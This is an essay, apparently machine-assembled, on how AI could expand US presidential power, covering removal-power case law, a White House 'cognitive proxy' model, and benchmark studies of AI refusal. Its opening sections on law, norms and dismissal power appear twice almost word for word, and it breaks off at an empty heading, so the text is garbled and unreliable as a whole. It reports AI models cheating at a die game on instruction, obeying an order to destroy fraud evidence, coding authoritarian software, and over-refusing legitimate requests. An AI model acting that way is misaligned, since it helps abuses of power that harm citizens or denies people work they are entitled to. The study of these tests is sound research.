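# AI, presidential power and democratic norms in the United States: the argument that the danger belongs to no party

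## What limits an American president today, and how much of it is law?

The president of the United States heads the executive branch, which includes the armed forces, the intelligence services, and the departments and agencies that carry out the laws Congress passes. Critics on the right, on the left and in law schools have argued that artificial intelligence could make the office much more powerful, and that the danger would be the same whichever party held it. Their argument depends on what limits a president now. Some limits are legal and come from the Constitution, statutes, court orders and Congress's control of money. Others are democratic norms, the unwritten rules of restraint that officials follow though no court would enforce them. The rest are practical, because one person cannot read everything, make every decision and supervise all the work of nearly three million employees.

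### Law

Congress makes the laws and the budget, and the president has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed". The Senate must approve Cabinet members, and only Congress may declare war. In *What Will Come of Trump's Radical Remaking of the Presidency?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2026) describes these limits and lists how Donald Trump has pushed against them in his second term. Trump ordered an end to birthright citizenship, imposed tariffs under emergency powers, closed the foreign aid agency that Congress had established, left appropriated money unspent, fired employees whom statutes protect, and began a major war without asking Congress. Lower courts blocked many of these measures, and the Supreme Court reversed both the citizenship order and the emergency tariffs. The Court had not yet ruled on many of the others when Fukuyama wrote in August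 2026.

Control of spending is Congress's most secure power over a president. In a separate opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the power to dismiss officials, Justice Neil Gorsuch identified appropriations as the main way Congress can still influence how a president uses delegated power. But this power works better for stopping things than for starting them, because Congress can refuse a president funds but cannot spend the money itself. After Richard Nixon, a Republican, withheld money for programs he disliked, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which requires a president to get Congress's agreement to cancel spending. The unspent appropriations on Fukuyama's list revive that dispute.

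### Norms

Much of what Americans expect from a president is not written in any statute. One such expectation is that presidents stay out of individual prosecutions. Maurene Comey, a career federal prosecutor, claims that she lost her job because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director, or because of her perceived politics. In an early ruling in her lawsuit, *Comey v. DOJ* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that the government did not dispute her facts at that stage and argued only that she had sued in the wrong place. Joe Biden, a Democrat, also strained this expectation in December 2024, when he broke his promise not to pardon his son Hunter, whom his own Justice Department had prosecuted.

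Another custom protects the members of regulatory commissions. No statute shields members of the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Election Commission from dismissal, but Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter* that they were generally independent in practice. Biden departed from this kind of restraint on his first day in office in 2021, when he dismissed the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board ten months before the counsel's term ended. Trump went much further. He has dismissed dozens of commission members whom statutes did protect, according to *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research agency.

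An episode at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in early 2025 shows how such customs weaken. Lina Khan, the outgoing Democratic chair, followed custom by resigning her seat so that the new president, Donald Trump, could fill it. Soon afterwards Trump fired the two remaining Democratic commissioners, which gives the next outgoing chair less reason to follow the custom.

The size of the Supreme Court also depends mostly on restraint. Congress sets the number of justices by ordinary statute, so a president with a friendly majority could ask for more. Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat angered by a run of defeats in the Court, did so in 1937, but the Senate did not pass his plan even though Democrats controlled the chamber.

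### The power to dismiss

One of those defeats concerned the power to dismiss officials, which now determines how much of the executive branch a president can command. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Under the unitary executive theory, this means the president controls all executive power and can dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Constitution has no clause on removing officials except by impeachment, so the dispute has gone to the courts.

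President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. Myers sued for back pay. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court sided with the president, reasoning that someone who must execute the laws through others has to be able to remove them.

Nine years later the justices changed direction. Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) a unanimous Court upheld the statute, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and so did not belong to the president. Congress then created a series of "independent" agencies whose leaders a president could not dismiss at will.

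*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) extended the exception to criminal law. Congress had protected an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated alleged crimes by senior officials, from dismissal without good cause. Seven justices upheld the protection because they found that it did not unduly interfere with the president's own work. Only Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, but by *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) his view had become the majority's. The Court struck down the protection of the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and held that presidents can generally dismiss executive officials at will. It kept two exceptions, for expert commissions like the FTC and for some lower-ranking officials.

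The first of these exceptions lasted six more years. In 2025 Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the labor board and Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and in both cases the Supreme Court suspended lower-court orders that would have reinstated them during their lawsuits. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can now likely fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

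On the same day, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she contests her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. They held that a president needs cause to remove a governor and must first give notice and a hearing, but they did not decide whether Trump had cause. The majority relied on the history of the early national banks, which Congress had placed beyond political control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the ruling as the only exception so far to the rule for high-level officers.

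Courts have not settled how far down the ranks the president's removal power reaches. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled *Morrison* as well. Trial judges have so far resisted extending the theory to career staff. In Maurene Comey's case, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the claim that civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). According to Lawfare, another federal judge, Michael Nachmanoff, answered "a clear 'no'" to the question of whether a limit on removing a lesser officer impedes the president's constitutional duty. Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, thinks such rulings matter for career workers who received similar letters (*Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections*). CBS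 News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* reported that an appeals court would take up the dismissal of two immigration judges in the autumn of 2026.

A president can also get around the civil service laws without winning in court. These laws exempt posts of a "policy-making" character, and the president can classify more posts that way. A 2026 rule did so for tens of thousands of posts, as Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*.

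### Is the theory a bad one?

Its supporters make a serious democratic argument. Voters elect one person to run the executive branch. If that person cannot dismiss the officials who run it, voters have nobody to punish when things go wrong. Chief Justice John Roberts built his opinion in *Slaughter* on this point, which he borrowed from Alexander Hamilton, who warned that an executive with several heads "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". James Madison described a chain in which the lowest officers depend on the president and the president depends on the community. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, argues that commissioners protected from removal made policy, brought cases and judged disputes affecting millions of people with no meaningful check on them.

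Support for the theory has not always come from one party, either. Roosevelt wanted this power, and a committee he appointed complained in 1937 of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. The conservative lawyer Zack Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter: Supreme Court Says Constitution Allows the President to Be President*, stressed that the ruling covers "any president". Even Fukuyama, who opposes the theory, grants that it has a certain logic. Nobody objects when a president replaces the head of NASA, and it is not obvious why a board should be different.

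His practical answer is that the executive branch has become so large that it needs some separation of powers inside it, above all to protect expertise from politicians who think short-term. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, argued from history that Congresses and presidents had been creating such agencies together since 1887. She saw no good reason to decide that they had all defied the Constitution.

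I find the most telling worry in the opinion of a justice who voted with the majority.

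## What limits an American president today, and how much of it is law?

The president heads the executive branch of the federal government, which includes the departments, the armed forces, the intelligence services and the agencies that carry out the laws Congress passes. Critics on the right, on the left and in the law schools have argued that artificial intelligence could make this office much more powerful, and that the danger would be the same whichever party held it. Their argument depends on what limits a president now. Some limits are legal, and come from the Constitution, statutes, court orders and Congress's control of money. Others are democratic norms, the unwritten rules of restraint that officials follow though no court would enforce them. The rest are practical, because one person cannot read, decide and supervise everything that a workforce of nearly three million does.

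### Law

Congress makes the laws and the budget, and the president has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed". The Senate must approve Cabinet members, and only Congress may declare war. In *What Will Come of Trump's Radical Remaking of the Presidency?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2026) describes these limits and lists how Donald Trump has pushed against them in his second term. Trump ordered an end to birthright citizenship, imposed tariffs under emergency powers, closed the foreign aid agency that Congress had established, left appropriated money unspent, fired employees protected by statute, and began a major war without asking Congress. Lower courts blocked many of the measures, and the Supreme Court reversed the citizenship order and the emergency tariffs. It had not yet ruled on many of the others when Fukuyama wrote in August 2026.

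Control of spending is the power over presidents that Congress holds most securely. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about the power to dismiss officials, identified appropriations as the main way Congress can still influence how a president uses delegated power. But this power works better for stopping things than for starting them, because Congress can refuse a president funds but cannot spend them itself. After Richard Nixon, a Republican, withheld money for programs he disliked, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which requires a president to get Congress's agreement before canceling spending. The unspent appropriations on Fukuyama's list revive the dispute over whether a president can withhold money that Congress has approved.

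### Norms

Much of what Americans expect from a president appears in no statute, including the expectation that presidents stay out of individual prosecutions. Maurene Comey, a career federal prosecutor, claims that she lost her job because her father is James Comey, the former FBI director, or because of her perceived politics. In an early ruling in her lawsuit, *Comey v. DOJ* (2026), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted that the government did not dispute her facts at that stage and argued only that she had sued in the wrong place. Joe Biden, a Democrat, strained the same expectation in a different way in December 2024, when he broke his promise not to pardon his son Hunter, whom his own Justice Department had prosecuted.

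Another custom protects members of regulatory commissions from dismissal. No statute shields members of the Securities and Exchange Commission or the Federal Election Commission, yet, as Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter*, they were generally independent in practice. Biden weakened this kind of restraint on his first day in office in 2021, when he dismissed the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board ten months before the counsel's term ended. Trump has weakened it much further. He has dismissed dozens of commission members whom statutes did protect, according to *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, which does nonpartisan research for Congress.

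Such customs can break down when one side stops seeing a reason to follow them. In early 2025 Lina Khan, the outgoing Democratic chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), resigned her seat so that President Trump could fill it, as former chairs customarily do. Soon afterwards Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, which gives the next outgoing chair less reason to resign.

The size of the Supreme Court also depends mostly on restraint. Congress sets the number of justices by ordinary statute, so a president with a friendly majority there could ask it to add more. Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, did so in 1937 after a run of defeats in the Court. The Senate let the plan die even though Democrats controlled the chamber.

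### The power to dismiss

One of those defeats concerned the power to dismiss officials, which now determines how much of the executive branch a president can command. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president. Under the unitary executive theory, the president therefore controls all executive power and can dismiss those who exercise it. Apart from impeachment, the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials, so the dispute has gone through the courts.

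The leading case on the president's power to remove officials is *Myers v. United States* (1926). Woodrow Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required, and Myers sued for back pay. The Supreme Court sided with the president, reasoning that a president who relies on others to execute the laws must be able to remove those people.

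Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices changed direction. Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A unanimous Court upheld the statute, reasoning that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial and so did not belong to the president. Congress then created a series of "independent" agencies whose leaders a president could not dismiss at will.

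*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) extended the exception to the independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated alleged crimes by senior officials. Seven justices upheld the counsel's protection from dismissal at will because they found that it did not unduly interfere with the president's own work. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone, but by *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) his view had become the majority's. The Court struck down the protection of the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and declared dismissal at will the general rule, with exceptions only for expert commissions like the FTC and for some lesser officials.

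The exception for commissions lasted six more years. In 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the labor board and Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and in both cases the Supreme Court suspended lower-court orders that would have kept them at work while they sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now likely fire members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

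On the same day, the justices voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she contests her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. They held that a president needs cause to remove a governor and must first give notice and a hearing, but they did not decide whether Trump had cause. The majority relied on the history of the early national banks, which the founders had kept at a distance from politics. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve's protection as the only exception so far to the rule for high-level officers.

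Courts have not settled how far down the ranks the president's removal power reaches. *A President Unbound*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled *Morrison* as well. Some trial judges have resisted extending the theory to career staff. Wagner (2026), in *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, reported that Judge Jesse Furman, in Maurene Comey's case, rejected the claim that civil service law usurps presidential power. Lawfare reported that another federal judge, Michael Nachmanoff, clearly rejected the idea that a limit on removing a lesser officer impedes the president's constitutional duty. Chuzi (2026), a lawyer for dismissed employees, thinks such rulings matter for career workers who received similar dismissal letters, as he writes in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service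 protections*. Higher courts may disagree. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* reported that an appeals court would take up the dismissal of two immigration judges in the autumn of 2026.

A president can also get around the civil service laws without winning in court. The laws exempt posts of a "policy-making" character, and the president can try to classify more posts that way. A 2026 rule did so for tens of thousands of posts, as Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter*.

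### The case for one person in charge

Supporters of the theory have a serious democratic argument. Voters elect one person to run the executive branch. If that person cannot dismiss the officials who do the work, voters have nobody to punish when it goes wrong. Chief Justice John Roberts based his opinion in *Slaughter* on this point, which he took from Alexander Hamilton, who warned that an executive of several heads "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, gives a modern version of the complaint, that commissioners protected from dismissal made policy, brought cases and judged disputes affecting millions of people with no meaningful check on them.

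The theory has not always belonged to one party, either. Roosevelt wanted this power, and a committee he appointed complained in 1937 of a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government. The conservative writer Zack Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter: Supreme Court Says Constitution Allows the President to Be President*, stressed that the ruling covers "any president". Even Fukuyama, who opposes the theory, grants that it has a certain logic. Nobody objects when a president replaces the head of NASA, which raises the question of why a board should be different.

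His own answer is a practical one, that the executive branch has become so large that it needs some separation of powers inside it, above all to protect expertise from politicians who think short-term. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, argued from history instead. Congresses and presidents had been creating such agencies together since 1887, and she did not believe that all of them had been defying the Constitution.

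Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the ruling's consequences. Congress gave the independent agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, as well as to enforce the law, and it may have done so only because no president controlled them, as the president now does. He wrote that a company out of favor with the White House might survive an investigation by the communications regulator, but asked whether it could also survive a hostile trade rule, a workplace safety case and a prosecution under a new securities rule. He considers elections a good check but thinks they cannot be the only one. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), an essay wholly critical of the ruling, credits him with the starkest account of its consequences.

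### Why the office keeps growing

The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. described the long growth of one-person rule in *The Imperial Presidency* in 1973, as Nixon's Watergate scandal unfolded. That growth continued after Nixon. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein observes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that every administration since, Democratic or Republican, has argued for broad executive authority, because each party wants presidential power when it holds the office.

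White House review of regulations is a good example of how presidential power builds up, because presidents have little reason to give up the powers they inherit. Ronald Reagan ordered the review for executive agencies in 1981, Bill Clinton kept it under his own order in 1993, and Trump extended it to many independent agencies in 2025.

Congress can hand power to the president much more easily than it can take it back. It once used the "legislative veto", a clause that let legislators cancel an executive decision without passing a new law, and by 1983 it had written nearly 300 of them into statutes. That year the Supreme Court held these clauses unconstitutional. Since then Congress has needed a new law to take power back, and the president can veto it. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch calls the result a ratchet, because a simple majority can delegate a power but retrieving it may take two-thirds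 of both houses. Judges' habit of deferring to presidents in emergencies has also shifted power toward the president.

### Practical friction

Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department attorney, argues in his lecture that the real constraint on presidents has always been practical, and that lawyers have been looking at the wrong limit. Even a diligent president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and officials further down settle everything else. Civil servants can delay an order, read it narrowly or quietly resist it, and often they do not know what the president wants. Harry Truman said of Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army," and predicted that he would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

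The federal workforce has shrunk since Rozenshtein put it at nearly three million. The Washington Times (2026), using Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, reported 2,683,000 federal employees for February 2026, the fewest since 1966 and over 352,000 fewer than when Trump returned to office. The government's personnel office counted fewer, 2,084,618 in January, according to *US Federal Workforce Numbers Drop to Lowest Level Since 2015* (Athrappully, 2026). Part of the gap exists because the two offices count different workers. Personnel office figures leave out postal workers and the military, according to *How the Trump administration's workforce cuts stack up against federal employment history* (Federal News Network, 2025). The cuts were uneven. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that 22 large agencies lost more than 11 percent of their staff between December 2024 and January 2026, but the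 Department of Education lost over 45 percent and Homeland Security about 1 percent.

A smaller workforce does not by itself give a president more control. It leaves fewer people to resist an order but also fewer to carry it out, and two million employees are still far too many for one person to watch.

AI could change that. Software can already read and sort messages from employees in bulk, and Rozenshtein expects it to later act as a "cognitive proxy", applying a president's predicted preferences to decisions the president never sees. *Humphrey's Executor* was still law when he gave his lecture in October 2025, but it no longer was eight months later. Broadly, he fears that AI may remove the practical limits on a president while the legal ones stay as they are or weaken. He could be wrong, either because the practical limits prove harder to remove than he expects or because Congress and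 the courts tighten the legal ones as the practical ones disappear.

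## How could AI give a president control of the whole executive branch?

In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein named five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House: emergencies that never end, enforcement of every law against everyone, enough government messaging to drown out other voices, military and intelligence systems too secret and opaque for outsiders to check, and a cognitive proxy that carries the president's preferences into every office. The first four extend what a president can do, while the cognitive proxy would make the rest of the government follow the president more closely. It would also strengthen the other four, for example by letting an emergency order take effect in every agency at once.

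### Building the proxy

White House staff would collect the president's campaign speeches, policy statements, executive orders, social media posts and signing statements (the comments presidents attach to new laws), all of which are public. They would keep the collection up to date and give recent remarks more weight than old ones. They would then train a language model on it to predict the president's opinion on questions the president had never considered.

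Next, agencies would have to send their work through the model. At present, officials from different offices write a memo together and usually settle the matter themselves. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein compared the model to an oracle that officials must consult before they adopt any policy. If the Environmental Protection Agency drafted a rule on wetlands permits, the model would compare the draft with the president's energy policy and flag any conflicts.

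The model's predictions could drift away from the president's views. To prevent this, someone in the White House would regularly show the president a sample of its recent decisions and use the answers to correct it. Rozenshtein assumes that a chief of staff already does something similar with people. In an abstract for the Law and Technology Workshop (2025), he described the result as a branch of government that "thinks with the President's mind".

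Rozenshtein guesses that 99 percent of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases rather than making policy. These cases include Social Security claims, import fees and immigration applications, and they are the easiest part of the work to automate. He told Goldsmith that a model to score every asylum application "would not be rocket science". The White House could tune it to refuse everyone under Trump, or to be as generous as possible if Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the left-wing Democratic congresswoman, were president.

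Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, doubted that a model could learn a president's preferences well enough. He cited the American attack on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have wanted the second strike as long as it caused him no trouble, and conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and may not exist on some questions. But he thinks the proxy would matter least in cases like this one, where senior aides are already trying to work out what the president wants, and most in distant offices that the White House never looks at. In those offices, it would only have to predict the president's wishes better than the present chain of officials does.

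Two of Goldsmith's other objections are harder to answer. The first was that officials learn things from arguing with each other that aren't in any speech, and that a sensible president might prefer models trained on the views of a trusted expert, such as the secretary of defense. Rozenshtein agreed that there might be many such models, but replied that they would still strengthen the president's control. Goldsmith was also very skeptical that the government could build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely conceded the point for the complete version, but said that even a 10 percent more powerful executive would be a "massively big deal". A modest version, in which the White House automates one kind of decision at a time, starting with those that involve many similar cases, is more plausible.

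### What disappears with the officials

AI agents could go further than a proxy that checks human officials' work and replace many of those officials. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask what the country would lose if that happened.

Most obviously, replacing officials with AI agents could remove people who might refuse the president's illegal orders. Officials can refuse because the law protects employees who won't break it, because a later administration may prosecute those who comply, and because they have moral and political commitments of their own. AI agents have none of these incentives by default, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimize them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

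Employees also talk to journalists and to Congress. The three lawyers list scandals under presidents of both parties that came out only because insiders spoke up. The My Lai massacre took place under Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, and the abuses at Abu Ghraib under George W. Bush, a Republican. Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance and the exposure of Fast and Furious, a failed operation against gun trafficking, embarrassed Barack Obama's administration. Any government will build its AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may prefer them for the work they most want to hide. Software can keep a complete log of its instructions, which human conspirators rarely do, but the log helps only if someone outside the president's control can read it.

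AI also makes it harder to hold people responsible. A court cannot imprison a program as it can an official. The people who instruct the program remain liable, but there may be very few of them, and a president can pardon federal crimes. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that if an AI system hacked a rival politician, it might be hard to establish that the government was behind it.

Officials' refusals have had mixed success in restraining presidents. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, then fired Cox. A refusal in March 2004 achieved more. James Comey, then deputy attorney general, relied on legal work by Goldsmith in refusing to certify that a secret surveillance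 program was lawful. Bush renewed the program anyway, but changed it once Comey and other senior officials were ready to resign.

Officials have resisted Democratic presidents too. In 2012 a group of immigration agents sued the Obama administration over an order to stop deporting many people who had arrived in the country as children. They argued that the order made them break immigration law. The courts dismissed their case without settling that question, and lawyers still disagree about whether the order was legal.

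### Two hundred officials or five

The more officials an unlawful order needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an order needs 200 officials and each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1.8 percent (0.98^200). If AI agents do most of the work and the order needs only five officials, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

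This calculation assumes that each official decides independently, but officials read the same legal advice and see which colleagues lose their jobs. If the 200 work in ten offices and everyone in an office decides alike, the chance that nobody refuses is about 82 percent. If all 200 decide alike, it is 98 percent, and they would protect the public no better than one official. A president can also choose whom to ask and replace those who refuse, as Nixon did until he reached Bork. Influence between colleagues can also help, because one public refusal may encourage others. But on balance, a large staff protects the public less than the calculation suggests, especially if the White House has hired for loyalty.

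Copies of a single AI model come close to the worst case, because two hundred copies that receive the same order will mostly react in the same way. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, raises a related concern that one model's errors can repeat across many conversations and become harder to correct.

Uniformity would be an advantage if the model reliably refused, because the White House could not find a more willing copy. The model would have to be very reliable, though, because its operator can ask again. If a model refuses nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance that it complies at least once. A human official would remember the earlier requests and might tell a reporter about them before the tenth.

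### Do AI models refuse?

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues compared people and AI models using a game in which players report a die roll and earn more for higher numbers, even if they lie. They asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to do the reporting. They gave these instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus for following them.

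People and GPT-4 almost always followed honest instructions, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. When told to cheat as much as possible in a die game, people complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time. The gap remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and machines the instructions meant for people. In a second game, players could hide income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. People complied with 26 percent of the fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 with 61 percent.

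Newer models did no better in the die game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on these three models. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instructions. This would do little to restrain a president, because the person giving the improper order would have to add the ban.

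Köbis and colleagues also found that people cheat more when they don't have to ask for it explicitly. About 95 percent were honest when they reported their own die rolls, but only about 15 percent were honest when they set a machine's goal somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A White House that told an AI system to maximize deportations or budget savings would be giving the same kind of instruction, without anyone having to write down an unlawful order.

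However, a game for small sums is very different from a constitutional crisis, and models behave differently when the stakes are obvious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 prompts asking them to violate the laws of war, for example by advising on how to target civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cheated at dice almost every time, refused more than 98 percent.

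The same model refused consistently in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), an experiment in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to destroy evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 did too, but Amazon's Nova 2 always obeyed, and xAI's Grok 4 obeyed half the time. It seems that a model may refuse to help with a flagrant crime even if it would tell a petty lie. This offers some reassurance that AI would refuse to assist in a massacre, but less that it would refuse to help a president quietly misuse the office.

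In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andy Hall tested requests closer to those a government might make. In March 2026 he gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian regimes, at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent.

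At the hardest level, Hall asked for routine programming work on software whose code made its authoritarian purpose plain. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database that gave citizens social credit scores. Opus 4.6 once refused to improve code for finding political dissidents and disrupting their activities, but Hall calls such refusals very rare. The models' compliance at this level is the most worrying result for government work, because bureaucracies divide large projects into small, innocent-looking tasks. Human officials can also miss the purpose of their work, but colleagues, newspapers and years in the job can help them discover it.

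Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, later reported that Anthropic had adopted his test under the name "Undermining liberal democracy" and that Claude 4.8 had scored better on it. Hall wants future scenarios kept secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. According to *The Alignment Tax*, from the commentary blog Live in the Future, a later run of the test covered 20 models, and Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of requests while Llama 4 Maverick refused none. A government that wanted an obedient model could therefore choose a different supplier.

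Models refused much less often in a broader test from October 2026. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models requests from users who wanted to gain power at someone else's expense. On average the models refused 23.6 percent of them. They refused 13.8 percent when a single person would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would. They were also more cautious than average about requests set in government. These rates do not measure obedience to unlawful orders, because the requests named no illegal methods and some amounted to ordinary ambition. But Martorell and colleagues found no clear sign, in any single type of request, that models treated already dominant users differently from newcomers. That matters here because the user would be the country's most powerful official.

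An agency could also change a model's behavior with standing instructions, which the model receives before any user's request. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies, tested 17 models with a simple set of authoritarian instructions. Only two proved robust, and authoritarian tendencies grew sharply in the others. Hall tested the models without standing instructions, so his results may overstate how often the same models would refuse in a department that had written its own.

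Some developers want their models to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But the company prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline a task rather than take drastic action on its own. A model that follows this guidance might refuse some of the orders that human officials would have refused, but it would rarely leak information as some of them would have. Government versions may also differ from public ones. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) quotes Anthropic telling *TIME* that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit this constitution".

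Models can also refuse too much. In the tests for *Blind Refusal* (2026), models declined three-quarters of requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, even though the researchers had excluded requests with dangerous uses. A model that refuses this way might stop a president from breaking a statute, but it might also refuse to help a civil servant get around an improper White House directive, because it would treat the directive as another rule.

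### The case for obedience

Officials can obstruct lawful and popular policies as easily as unlawful ones. Goldsmith reminded Rozenshtein that nobody elects the bureaucracy, and that presidents as far back as Thomas Jefferson wanted to control it. He asked why the result should be called dictatorship if the AI obeys the law and the president it serves won an election. Even O'Keefe and colleagues see significant benefits in helping presidents carry out their policies.

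The arithmetic supports Goldsmith here. If each of 200 officials has a 2 percent chance of obstructing a lawful policy, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of them will. So friction is worthwhile only if officials resist unlawful orders much more often than lawful ones. Suppose each official has a 2 percent chance of resisting an unlawful order and a 0.1 percent chance of resisting a lawful one. Then someone resists 98 percent of the unlawful orders but only 18 percent of the lawful ones, a trade-off many people would accept. Neither Goldsmith nor Rozenshtein offers real figures. The immigration agents' lawsuit also shows that officials and presidents may sincerely disagree about which orders are lawful.

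The democratic argument works best for decisions that a president has actually made. With a cognitive proxy, most decisions would be predictions of what the president would decide on questions that neither the president nor the voters had considered. The unelected staff who chose the training data and picked the samples for correction would hold a large share of the president's power. Chief Justice Roberts's argument from responsibility would also be weaker, because a president who disliked the results could blame the software.

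Voters elect Congress as well, and an agency's duties come from the statutes Congress passes. Goldsmith allowed for this by assuming that the law would constrain the AI. Rozenshtein answered that Goldsmith's argument depends heavily on this assumption, that nobody yet knows how to build AI that reliably follows the law, and that Congress may lack the will to require it. He also thinks that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service expresses the public's wishes better than any one of them alone. He admits that people who reject that view will have less reason to object to the proxy, but suggests that they imagine a president from the other party with the same power.

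Hall raises a different difficulty, which is that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could serve honest administration or repression, and the model often lacks the context to tell which. If private companies train their models to refuse such work, they put their own judgment above that of an elected government. This is a strong objection to letting companies decide what a government may do, but a weaker one to having models refuse orders that a statute or court has already forbidden, because judges and elected legislators set those limits.

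Much of what supporters want from AI does not require a cognitive proxy. An immigration agency could use software to decide asylum cases faster under published rules. A president who wanted different results could change those rules openly, so that Congress, the courts and voters could see the change.

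## How does AI change surveillance and the enforcement of law?

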